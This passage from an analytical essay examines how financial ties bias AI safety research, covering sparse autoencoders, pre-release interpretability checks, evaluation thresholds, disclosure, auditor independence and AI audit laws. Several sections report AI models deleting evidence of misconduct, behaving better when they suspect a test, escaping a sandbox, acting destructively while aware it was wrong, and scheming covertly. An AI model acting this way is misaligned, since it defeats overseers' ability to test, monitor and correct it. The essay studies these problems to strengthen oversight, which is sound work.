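Other researchers could test the same tools because they could download the model and the autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simple alternatives on a wide range of datasets and found that the simple methods usually did as well or better. The team released its code. Two of the five authors had also worked on Google's experiment, so this wasn't a fully independent check.

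The paper mentions that surprisingly few failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in practical tasks had been published. Company money may not be the reason, because researchers who have spent years on a method can be too generous to it whoever pays them. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Several times, promising results fooled them until they tried harder to find a good alternative and the SAEs' advantage disappeared.

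In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial data with a known correct dictionary, then checked how much of that dictionary the autoencoders could find. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true entries, even though they captured about 71% of the variation in the data. A researcher who measured only the variation captured would have thought the tool was working well.

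Some researchers still defend autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that they are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. That would explain why Google's team found them useful for spotting the problem with question marks but not for detecting harmful requests, a task for which it already had labelled examples.

Companies have also reached different conclusions about the same tool. Smith and colleagues discuss an Anthropic study that found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting dangerous biology requests. The two teams used different tasks, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the clues in Google's task were concentrated at the end of the prompt, while the method that worked for Anthropic is better at picking up clues scattered throughout. A skeptic might instead suspect that Anthropic wanted the tool to succeed, because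 it had built much of its interpretability research around breaking models down into understandable parts. Outsiders could examine the first explanation by running both kinds of task on an open model, which they can't do when an evaluator and a company disagree about an unreleased one.

### Topics, closed models and publicity

Companies may influence which questions interpretability researchers ask more than what they conclude. According to *The case for independent AI safety funding*, companies favour work that suits their strengths, including certain forms of interpretability, and neglect interpretability on small models. A funder wrote this to attract donors, so it had an interest in finding gaps that only independent money could fill. But the claim is plausible, because a company with a huge model will probably want to understand that model.

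Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in 2026. It used to focus on a long-term effort to understand models fully, but now puts more weight on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This may well be the best use of the team's time, but it gives the company's current problems more influence over what the team studies. Other researchers may follow the team's lead. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

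A method that works on an open model the size of Gemma 2 may not work on the largest closed models. Outsiders can usually send questions to a closed model and read its answers, but they can't see the internal numbers that interpretability researchers study. So they may be able to check a company's method on an open model, but not what the company says it found in its best model.

Company leaders also promote interpretability as a route to safety, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in his April 2025 essay "The urgency of interpretability". If the public believes that companies will soon understand what is happening inside their models, it may be more willing to let them build more powerful ones. Strauss and colleagues criticise Anthropic for promoting this kind of work while criminals were using its models for recruitment fraud and malware. They think the company did too little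 research on such misuse, given the size of the problem. But they know about the misuse because Anthropic reported it, so promoting interpretability hadn't stopped the company from disclosing the problem.

A company can benefit from this optimism without changing any findings. If it hires interpretability researchers, gives them plenty of computing power and lets them publish whatever they like, the field will still look active and promising. Google's negative results are valuable partly because they countered that impression.

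### When interpretability supports a release

Interpretability becomes much more exposed when a company uses it to judge a model before launch. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes what the company believed was the first such use on a leading language model.

Anthropic was worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Models rarely misbehave when they say they are being tested, so a model that suspects a test could look safer than it would be in real use. It might also suspect a test without writing that down.

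The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Several features related to fake or fictional content had become more active on tests of misbehaviour during training. The team weakened 14 internal patterns that seemed linked to the model's suspicion and reran some of the tests.

| Test | How often the model said it was being tested | Normal rate of misbehaviour | Rate with the suspicion weakened |
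|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented situations that tempted it to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the pattern |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one invented situation, the model normally refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct, but it deleted the files with one of the patterns weakened. Interfering with ten randomly chosen patterns led to no misbehaviour in the 100 invented situations, so disruption alone probably didn't cause the increase.

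Anthropic was reassured that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same 100 situations without any interference. But 11% is only two or three situations more than 8–9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The sabotage test was more reassuring, because the older model misbehaved in it more than 40% of the time.

The team also had to decide how much to weaken each pattern. Too little would change nothing and too much would make the model write nonsense, so the team adjusted the strength by hand, aiming for the largest effect that left the output readable. A team that wanted a clean report could have weakened the patterns less and truthfully written that it had found almost no misbehaviour. Few readers would have noticed, and outsiders couldn't have tried other settings because they had no access to the model's internal numbers.

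This team used interpretability methods to do an evaluator's job. It examined a model before release, when a much worse result could have delayed the launch. It still published the unflattering conclusion that some of Anthropic's ordinary tests probably made the model look safer than it was. The same document says the model "very likely represents one of the most trustworthy systems yet released".

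Anthropic has continued to do this. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported that weakening the model's suspicion of tests modestly increased certain kinds of misbehaviour. The model might therefore be more likely to help with harmful misuse in real life than in tests. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation. Wondering about a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real life. thezvi thought it shouldn't be very hard to tell which explanation was right. An evaluator with a launch approaching might be tempted to leave such a question open.

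The researchers also choose how to label what they find, and a slightly different label could make the same activity sound harmless or alarming. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, lists some of the dictionary entries that Anthropic used to study Claude Mythos Preview, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, another AI model wrote most of the labels and people replaced some of them.

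But Anthropic has also used these methods to report worrying findings. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the company's interpretability analysis, the model was aware at the time that the actions were wrong. That finding makes the behaviour sound worse than an innocent mistake, and Anthropic could have left it out.

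Interpretability is one of several kinds of evidence that Anthropic uses. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the system card for two earlier models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to interpretability findings.

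Anthropic also uses its alignment assessments to argue that its models in general are safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives them as one of four reasons to think the models very probably don't have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. An interpretability researcher who contributes to these assessments may therefore affect far more than a single launch.

The same could be true of researchers who investigate accidents. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into the company's recent cybersecurity incidents, and that there is a growing need to explain the causes of such behaviour clearly to the public. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The company's reputation is at stake because the answer could influence whether the public blames a confusing test or a model that knew it was doing wrong.

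### Evaluation can be biased in either direction

Evaluators can face pressure to find more ability as well as less. Companies want high scores for general ability because they help to sell the model, but low scores for dangerous abilities because high ones may require costly safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports, on its first page of findings, that the model has improved in coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning but falls short of the company's threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons. Both findings may well be true, since designing a new weapon takes more than general scientific ability.

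An evaluator can honestly report a high or a low score for the same ability. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. An evaluator would report a success rate of 30% if the model gets one attempt, but 97% if it gets ten and any success counts. For a dangerous task, the second figure may be more realistic, because a determined attacker would keep trying. A company that allows ten attempts on coding tasks but only one on weapons tasks would make its model look both more capable and safer.

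Sometimes a company benefits from both a high and a low score for the same skill. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws in Anthropic's own test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Customers can use this skill to fix their software, but attackers can also use it to find flaws. Anthropic had written in the Opus 5.5 system card that it saw no sign the model could develop new ways to attack. The strong results for both models don't contradict this, because finding known flaws is different from inventing new attacks. But the company chooses which of these abilities to test most thoroughly and which to advertise.

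Tests of safeguards also matter to customers, who don't like a model that refuses harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. Customers will quickly notice if the first claim is wrong, but they may not find out that the second is wrong until someone misuses the model.

Even a small bias can matter when a result is close to a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much its models speed up AI research. In the Opus 5.5 system card, the company said its measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace. When it released Mythos 5.2 two months later, it again concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly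 3 times.

METR's estimate was for a different internal model, although thezvi thought the two had fairly similar abilities. An estimate of 1.9 is also below 2, so Anthropic's conclusion could be right. But with so much uncertainty, an evaluator could defend an answer on either side of the threshold, and the company had a reason to prefer one below it.

Some thresholds are also vague. In one biological risk exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still decided that it hadn't reached the higher biological threshold, partly because the model often made poor judgements. thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what result would have been high enough. If a company doesn't decide this in advance, it can always find a reason why the latest result falls short.

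### Alignment training

Alignment training makes a product more useful as well as safer. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so they will soon complain if the training fails in ways they can see. The company can more easily fool itself about rare or hidden behaviour, because its researchers' own tests may be the only evidence.

Interpretability researchers often test methods they invented. A strong result could help their careers and help the company funding them sell its model as safe.

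In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a joint study of training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against what their developers want. The method, called deliberative alignment, teaches a model to think through written rules before it acts. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*, the training greatly reduced scheming, but some covert actions remained. Part of the improvement came from models behaving better because they recognised that they were being tested.

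Reporting this problem counts in the researchers' favour, because a simpler success story would have benefited OpenAI. Apollo's involvement may have helped, since Apollo had less to gain from the training than OpenAI did. But the study can't show how often researchers leave such problems out.

Anthropic's newer results raise a similar question. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosed environment that they weren't supposed to leave. The models couldn't solve most of the tasks without escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes it harder to predict their behavior in the real world.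 Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% might therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

Companies also use AI models to help judge other AI models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators for that model came largely from the same model family, so they might agree because they share assumptions. An AI judge has no shares or job at stake, but it may overlook the same problems as the model it is judging, and the company chooses the judge.

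### Monitorability

A bad result in monitorability research could harm a company more than a failed evaluation. An evaluation usually concerns one model, and the company may be able to fix the problem with more training or a new safeguard. But if researchers find that people can't monitor a certain kind of model, the company might have to abandon that design, even if it is cheaper or more capable than the alternatives. All three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had argued for preserving monitorability, though the company denies dismissing them for that reason.

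Companies also have good reasons to want the truth, since an agent that hides its plans could damage their own systems. Some have published unwelcome findings. OpenAI made its admission about GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But both companies still released these models, so neither case shows what a company would do with a finding that required it to give up a product.

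Outsiders can study the written reasoning of open models, but they can't test a new design that exists only inside a company. They may not learn of it until the company has spent heavily on it, when acting on a warning would cost the most.

Interpretability research could also become more exposed if models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey argues that companies will then need better ways to inspect that thinking from the inside. This is a sensible response, but it could also give a company an excuse to adopt a profitable design that makes written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The company would then have a strong interest in believing that its interpretability tools could make up for the loss.

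Google's linear probe, for example, was almost perfect at detecting harmful requests from users. Google's team could train it on thousands of prompts that they knew to be harmful or harmless. Researchers have far fewer reliable examples of models hiding their intentions, so they would find it much harder to train a probe to detect a model's own bad intentions, or to tell whether it worked. A company might still be tempted to treat Google's result as evidence that probes can detect those intentions.

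## Which arrangements reduce the bias?

Most remedies address only one or two of the ways a financial tie can affect research. A contract that guarantees publication stops a company from burying a report, but the evaluator may still soften it. Paying the evaluator from a common fund removes one reason to soften it, but may achieve little if the company still chooses the evaluator.

### Disclosure

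Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include it. It doesn't remove the incentive, but it is meant to make readers more careful with a report by telling them who paid for it, and to encourage people to avoid ties they would be embarrassed to reveal.

Philosophers have recently argued about disclosure because AI companies now work with many of them. In 2026, O'Connor and Callender wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose relevant industry ties (quoted in Leiter Reports, 2026). They explain their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. More than 150 people signed the letter in its first week, according to Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, and some journals already had such a rule.

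Disclosure is useful even in philosophy, because readers can check an argument for themselves but can't see which arguments the author left out, or which questions the author dropped after a company started paying. The letter covers only journals, which is a problem for AI safety because much of the research comes out as blog posts, preprints and system cards. Even journals that require disclosure don't always get it, as the social media papers showed.

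AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it, but readers can use it to judge evaluations. By that standard, SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra was short. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, similarly recommends that evaluators "maximize transparency" by default, publishing enough for others to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. This is more useful than disclosing only who paid, because a reader who can repeat a test doesn't have to guess how biased it was.

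Disclosing a conflict can also make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict. Advisers may also exaggerate more after disclosing it, because they feel they have given fair warning or because they expect the client to discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both explanations in further experiments.

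Suppose a jar holds $15 in coins, and an adviser earns more if the client guesses high. If the client doesn't know about this incentive, the adviser says $18 and the client believes it. If the client does know, the adviser says $22, and the client, who is right to be suspicious, takes off $3 and guesses $19, which is further from the truth.

However, some experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge these results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This matters for AI safety because an evaluator who softens a finding may sincerely believe the softer version.

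In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used jars of coins to study advisers who had a reputation to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse, but say it may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients. AI evaluators mostly compete for the companies they test as clients, rather than the people who read their reports, so competition could reward the evaluators most generous to those companies.

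These experiments aren't a good argument for secrecy. Disclosure would have let the FrontierMath mathematicians choose whether to work for OpenAI. A few of a published report's many readers will also have the time and expertise to check it. But evaluators and companies shouldn't use disclosure to justify a tie that would otherwise be unacceptable.

### Keeping people with a stake out of the decision

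Recusal means someone with a stake in a decision leaves it to others. This works well at a large foundation, where another employee can assess an application from a colleague's spouse. It may work less well in an evaluation team of five, because the person with the conflict may be the only one who understands the test, and the other four may know what result that person wants.

Paying in-house researchers in cash instead of shares, or refusing company money as METR does, removes a financial stake in the findings. But in-house researchers could still lose their jobs, and METR still needs companies to give it access to their models.

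Another option is to stop evaluators from selling other services to the companies they test. Loewenstein and colleagues mention that American regulators brought about a similar separation between auditing and consulting at accounting firms. A rule like this would stop Accenture from both evaluating Anthropic's models and helping to promote them to businesses. The evidence that consulting fees make audits worse is mixed, but the rule would be easier to introduce now than after evaluators come to depend on the extra income.

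Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they evaluate. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) follows a California law on AI auditors through its drafts. An early draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law stops them only while they are taking part in the audit. It also makes people who had major responsibility for something at a company wait 12 months after leaving before they can audit it.

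The shorter restriction is partly justified, because a few companies offer a large share of the jobs in this field and a year-long ban might deter good people from auditing. But the final law does little to reduce bias in any auditors who hope to join the companies they check, as many of Anthropic's fellows have joined Anthropic.

### Guaranteed publication and a public register

An evaluator can ask for a contract that lets it publish anything it finds except genuine secrets. SecureBio works on roughly these terms. A good contract would also set a publication date, because a warning is much less useful months after launch. It would require the evaluator to mark every redaction, which METR didn't do in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

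Unlike a contract, a public register could show readers that an evaluation had ended without a report, if evaluators had to enter the company, the subject and the expected finishing date before they began. The entry could stay sealed until launch to protect the company's plans. Readers would then know if a company had withdrawn without announcing it, as METR allowed companies to do.

In the earlier example of withheld reports, if a known test had no published report, there was a 77% chance of a serious flaw. But some tests end early for innocent reasons, such as a lack of time or staff. If a fifth of all tests ended this way, regardless of their findings, the chance would be only 48%. So the register should also record why each unfinished test ended and who made that decision.

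Stricter registration rules seem to have improved the reporting of drug trials. But a register can help stop evaluators from softening their wording only if it includes the original plan, and the plan defines what counts as a serious flaw in a way they can't quietly change later.

California's AB 1405 will create a register of auditors, which will help the public identify them and report misconduct. The register won't list individual audits, so it won't show when an auditor begins a voluntary test and never reports on it.

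### A common fund

AI companies could pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Donations are too small and unpredictable to support enough independent testing, according to a proposal in Tech Policy Press for an AI Assessment Fund. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

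This would get money to evaluators quickly, but the Forum would be a poor choice to run the fund permanently. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", so the companies decide when to use them. If its members also controlled the fund, an evaluator that upset several of them could lose far more than one client's business.

Someone other than the company should also choose the evaluator, as in the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat. Evaluators assigned at random would have much less to lose by writing a harsh report, because the company couldn't reject them next time.

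Letting companies veto even one evaluator could bring the bias back. Suppose five evaluators are qualified for a job, and the fund picks one at random after letting the company reject one. If every company rejects the harshest evaluator, that evaluator will get no work, and the others' chance of each job will rise from 20% to 25%. Evaluators would then have a reason to avoid being the harshest. Companies need a way to object to a firm with poor security or close ties to a rival, but the fund should ask for evidence.

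According to BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, the professional standard ISAE 3000 already allows a regulator or other third party to commission an assessment, so the company under examination doesn't have to be the client. BABL AI is an audit firm and would benefit if more people used such standards.

There is also a legal precedent for collecting the money. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes each large AI company pay a share of what it costs the state to run the law. The levy doesn't pay for audits, which companies buy for themselves, but legislators could extend it to cover them. Finding enough evaluators is harder, and random assignment makes no difference if only one team can test for a particular biological danger.

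### Government testers

A government can pay testers from taxes, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. The institute's staff don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they test, so a company can't put them out of business by choosing a competitor. But they need the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and the institute's fund for independent research has taken money from OpenAI.

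Governments have their own reasons to soften a report. Ministers may want an AI company to build data centres in their country, or may use its models themselves. They can also classify a finding on national security grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was justified. Publicly funded research can also go unpublished, as the missing psychotherapy trials show.

Government testers are still useful because they face different pressures. If a government institute and an evaluator paid by the company both found a model safe, that would be more reassuring than the same finding from two evaluators who hoped for the company's business.

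### What the laws require

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. The table compares their main rules on independence.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a company need an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if it makes the most advanced models and its revenue is over $500 million | No | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may check compliance with state law |
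| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company, if it wants one | The law doesn't change this |
| Payment | The company may pay, but not according to the results | "Reasonable market rates", but not according to the results | "Reasonable compensation" is not in itself a conflict |
| Independence | Neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party" | The state must consider whether the auditor has "no operational or management dependence" on the company | The auditor may have no relationship that could "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence |
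| Who publishes the findings? | The company, with redactions | The law doesn't require publication | The auditor gives its report to the company, which needn't publish it |

Illinois has a stronger law on advanced AI than California or New York. It requires independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company can restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. As far as secrecy allows, it must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, which is more than readers of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* were given.

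However, the audit checks only whether the company met the law's requirements, which include following a safety plan that the company wrote itself, so a company with a weak plan could pass. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In Illinois, someone else will assess the companies, but they will still write much of the standard they are assessed against.

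The company will also choose and pay its auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. The Illinois rules are weaker in one respect, because the Gujarat system made plants change auditors after three years. An Illinois auditor could work for the same company indefinitely, so it would have a lot of future income to protect.

The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. AB 1405 is more likely to cover one, because it mentions business relationships. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* adds that Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors and no board to discipline them. An auditor who writes a dishonest report may therefore risk little more than a bad reputation.

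The penalties for companies are also small. The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum fine for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit, at $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and would be trivial for the largest. Bad publicity and a lawsuit from the state's attorney general may be stronger deterrents.

SB 813 creates a list of state-approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires these assessors to report relevant changes in their funding to the state each year. The state can also suspend or remove an assessor whose conflicts of interest impair its independence.

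An earlier draft of the law could have made the conflicts worse. If someone had sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the company had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A certificate would then have been worth a lot of money, giving companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so companies still have a reason to want a clean report, though a weaker one.

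AI companies will help shape the details. SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups, along with safety experts. OpenAI also said it hoped its recommendations on outside testing would inform emerging standards. Excluding companies would be a mistake because they know things about their systems that nobody else does, but they also have an interest in getting standards they already meet.

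The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is looser. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but describes it only in general terms. A company and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether four days is appropriate, and the company has more power to get its way.

None of the three American laws gives an auditor the right to publish its own report. The laws also deal more with audits of a company's procedures than with the rushed tests that SecureBio and others run on new models before launch. The pressure is probably greatest in those tests, which will still depend mainly on contracts and promises.

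### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and a company that broke its promise would face criticism rather than a fine. Its advantage is speed, since the Illinois audits don't start until 2028 and California's register of auditors could open as late as 2029.

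Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to host embedded evaluators. Both had made arrangements with outsiders by late November, though the researchers OpenAI dismissed think its terms fall short of the promise.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, may notice things that other outsiders can't, such as a cancelled test or a new model that nobody is monitoring. The company would also find it harder to choose which records they see. But these evaluators will get to know the staff and may come to share their views.

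Companies could reduce this risk by replacing embedded evaluators regularly and letting them report to someone off-site who has never met the staff. However, a new evaluator may need months to understand the company's systems, and Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation achieves little if the company still chooses and pays the replacement.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a suppressed finding even if no evaluator does. In the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024, staff from AI companies argued that the usual legal protections for whistleblowers were inadequate "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated (Washington Times, 2024). They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent organisations.

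From 2027, Illinois will bar AI companies from punishing safety staff for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", even if no law is broken. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large companies must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on any investigation. In California, the earlier *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) changed the Labor Code to protect safety staff too.

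The Illinois act protects staff who take their concerns to state or federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to deal with them. It doesn't list outside evaluators, safety groups or journalists, so a researcher who shared a worry with METR or Ryan Greenblatt, as the dismissed OpenAI researchers did, would get no protection from this part of the act for that conversation. There is a reason for the limit, since a company can't let every employee decide which outsiders to trust with its secrets. But an official who receives a technical warning may need to ask those same outsiders to understand it.

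The act could also help an employee who knows that their company has misled the public, because it bans seriously false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and employees can report violations. A company is not liable, though, for a statement it made in good faith that was reasonable at the time. This is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it means the law can do little about unconscious bias.

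People who work for auditors need protection as well. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 requires registered auditors to use impartial judgement and bans them from punishing staff who report a violation to the authorities. The ban could help an employee whose boss told them to soften a finding to please a client. It wouldn't help if the whole team had gradually become too generous without being told to.

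### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most of the few people who know how to do the job, because nearly all of them have probably had some contact with AI companies. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter article, describes Averi, a group founded by former OpenAI staff to set standards for AI audits. Miles Brundage and colleagues from 27 other institutions proposed eight principles for such audits, including independence. A rule against anyone who had ever worked for an AI company would exclude some of the people who have thought most about how to audit these companies.

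Strict rules can also be expensive to enforce. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of that law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a small nonprofit might not be able to afford. Each auditor's share could be smaller, because the final law may cost less and far more than 50 firms may register, since it covers audits of many kinds of AI. But large consulting firms can afford such costs more easily, and they are also more likely to have other business with AI companies.

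How much expertise is worth giving up depends on how biased the experts are. In the example of 1,000 models, an experienced team caught 80% of serious flaws but softened half of its adverse reports, so a model with a clean report had a 21% chance of a serious flaw. A less experienced team that reported everything honestly, with the same rate of false alarms, would produce more reliable clean reports if it caught more than about 43% of the flaws. If the experienced team softened only a tenth of its adverse reports, the less experienced team would have to catch about 72%. Nobody has measured how often evaluators soften their findings, so neither side can show that its preferred rules would make reports more reliable.

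Rules don't have to exclude everyone with ties to an AI company. Someone who left Google three years ago and owns no shares in it has much less at stake than someone negotiating for a job there. AB 1405 bases a similar distinction on what a person did for the company during the past 12 months. An evaluation team could also let experts with ties design and run the tests, while people without ties decide how serious the results are and write the conclusions. The experts could still influence those colleagues.

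The shortage of evaluators needn't be permanent either, because many beginners want to enter the field. A common fund could pay for their training and support careers that don't depend on any one company. Rules that become stricter over several years would give the field time to grow. They could first apply to tests done just before a launch, where bias would probably do the most harm.
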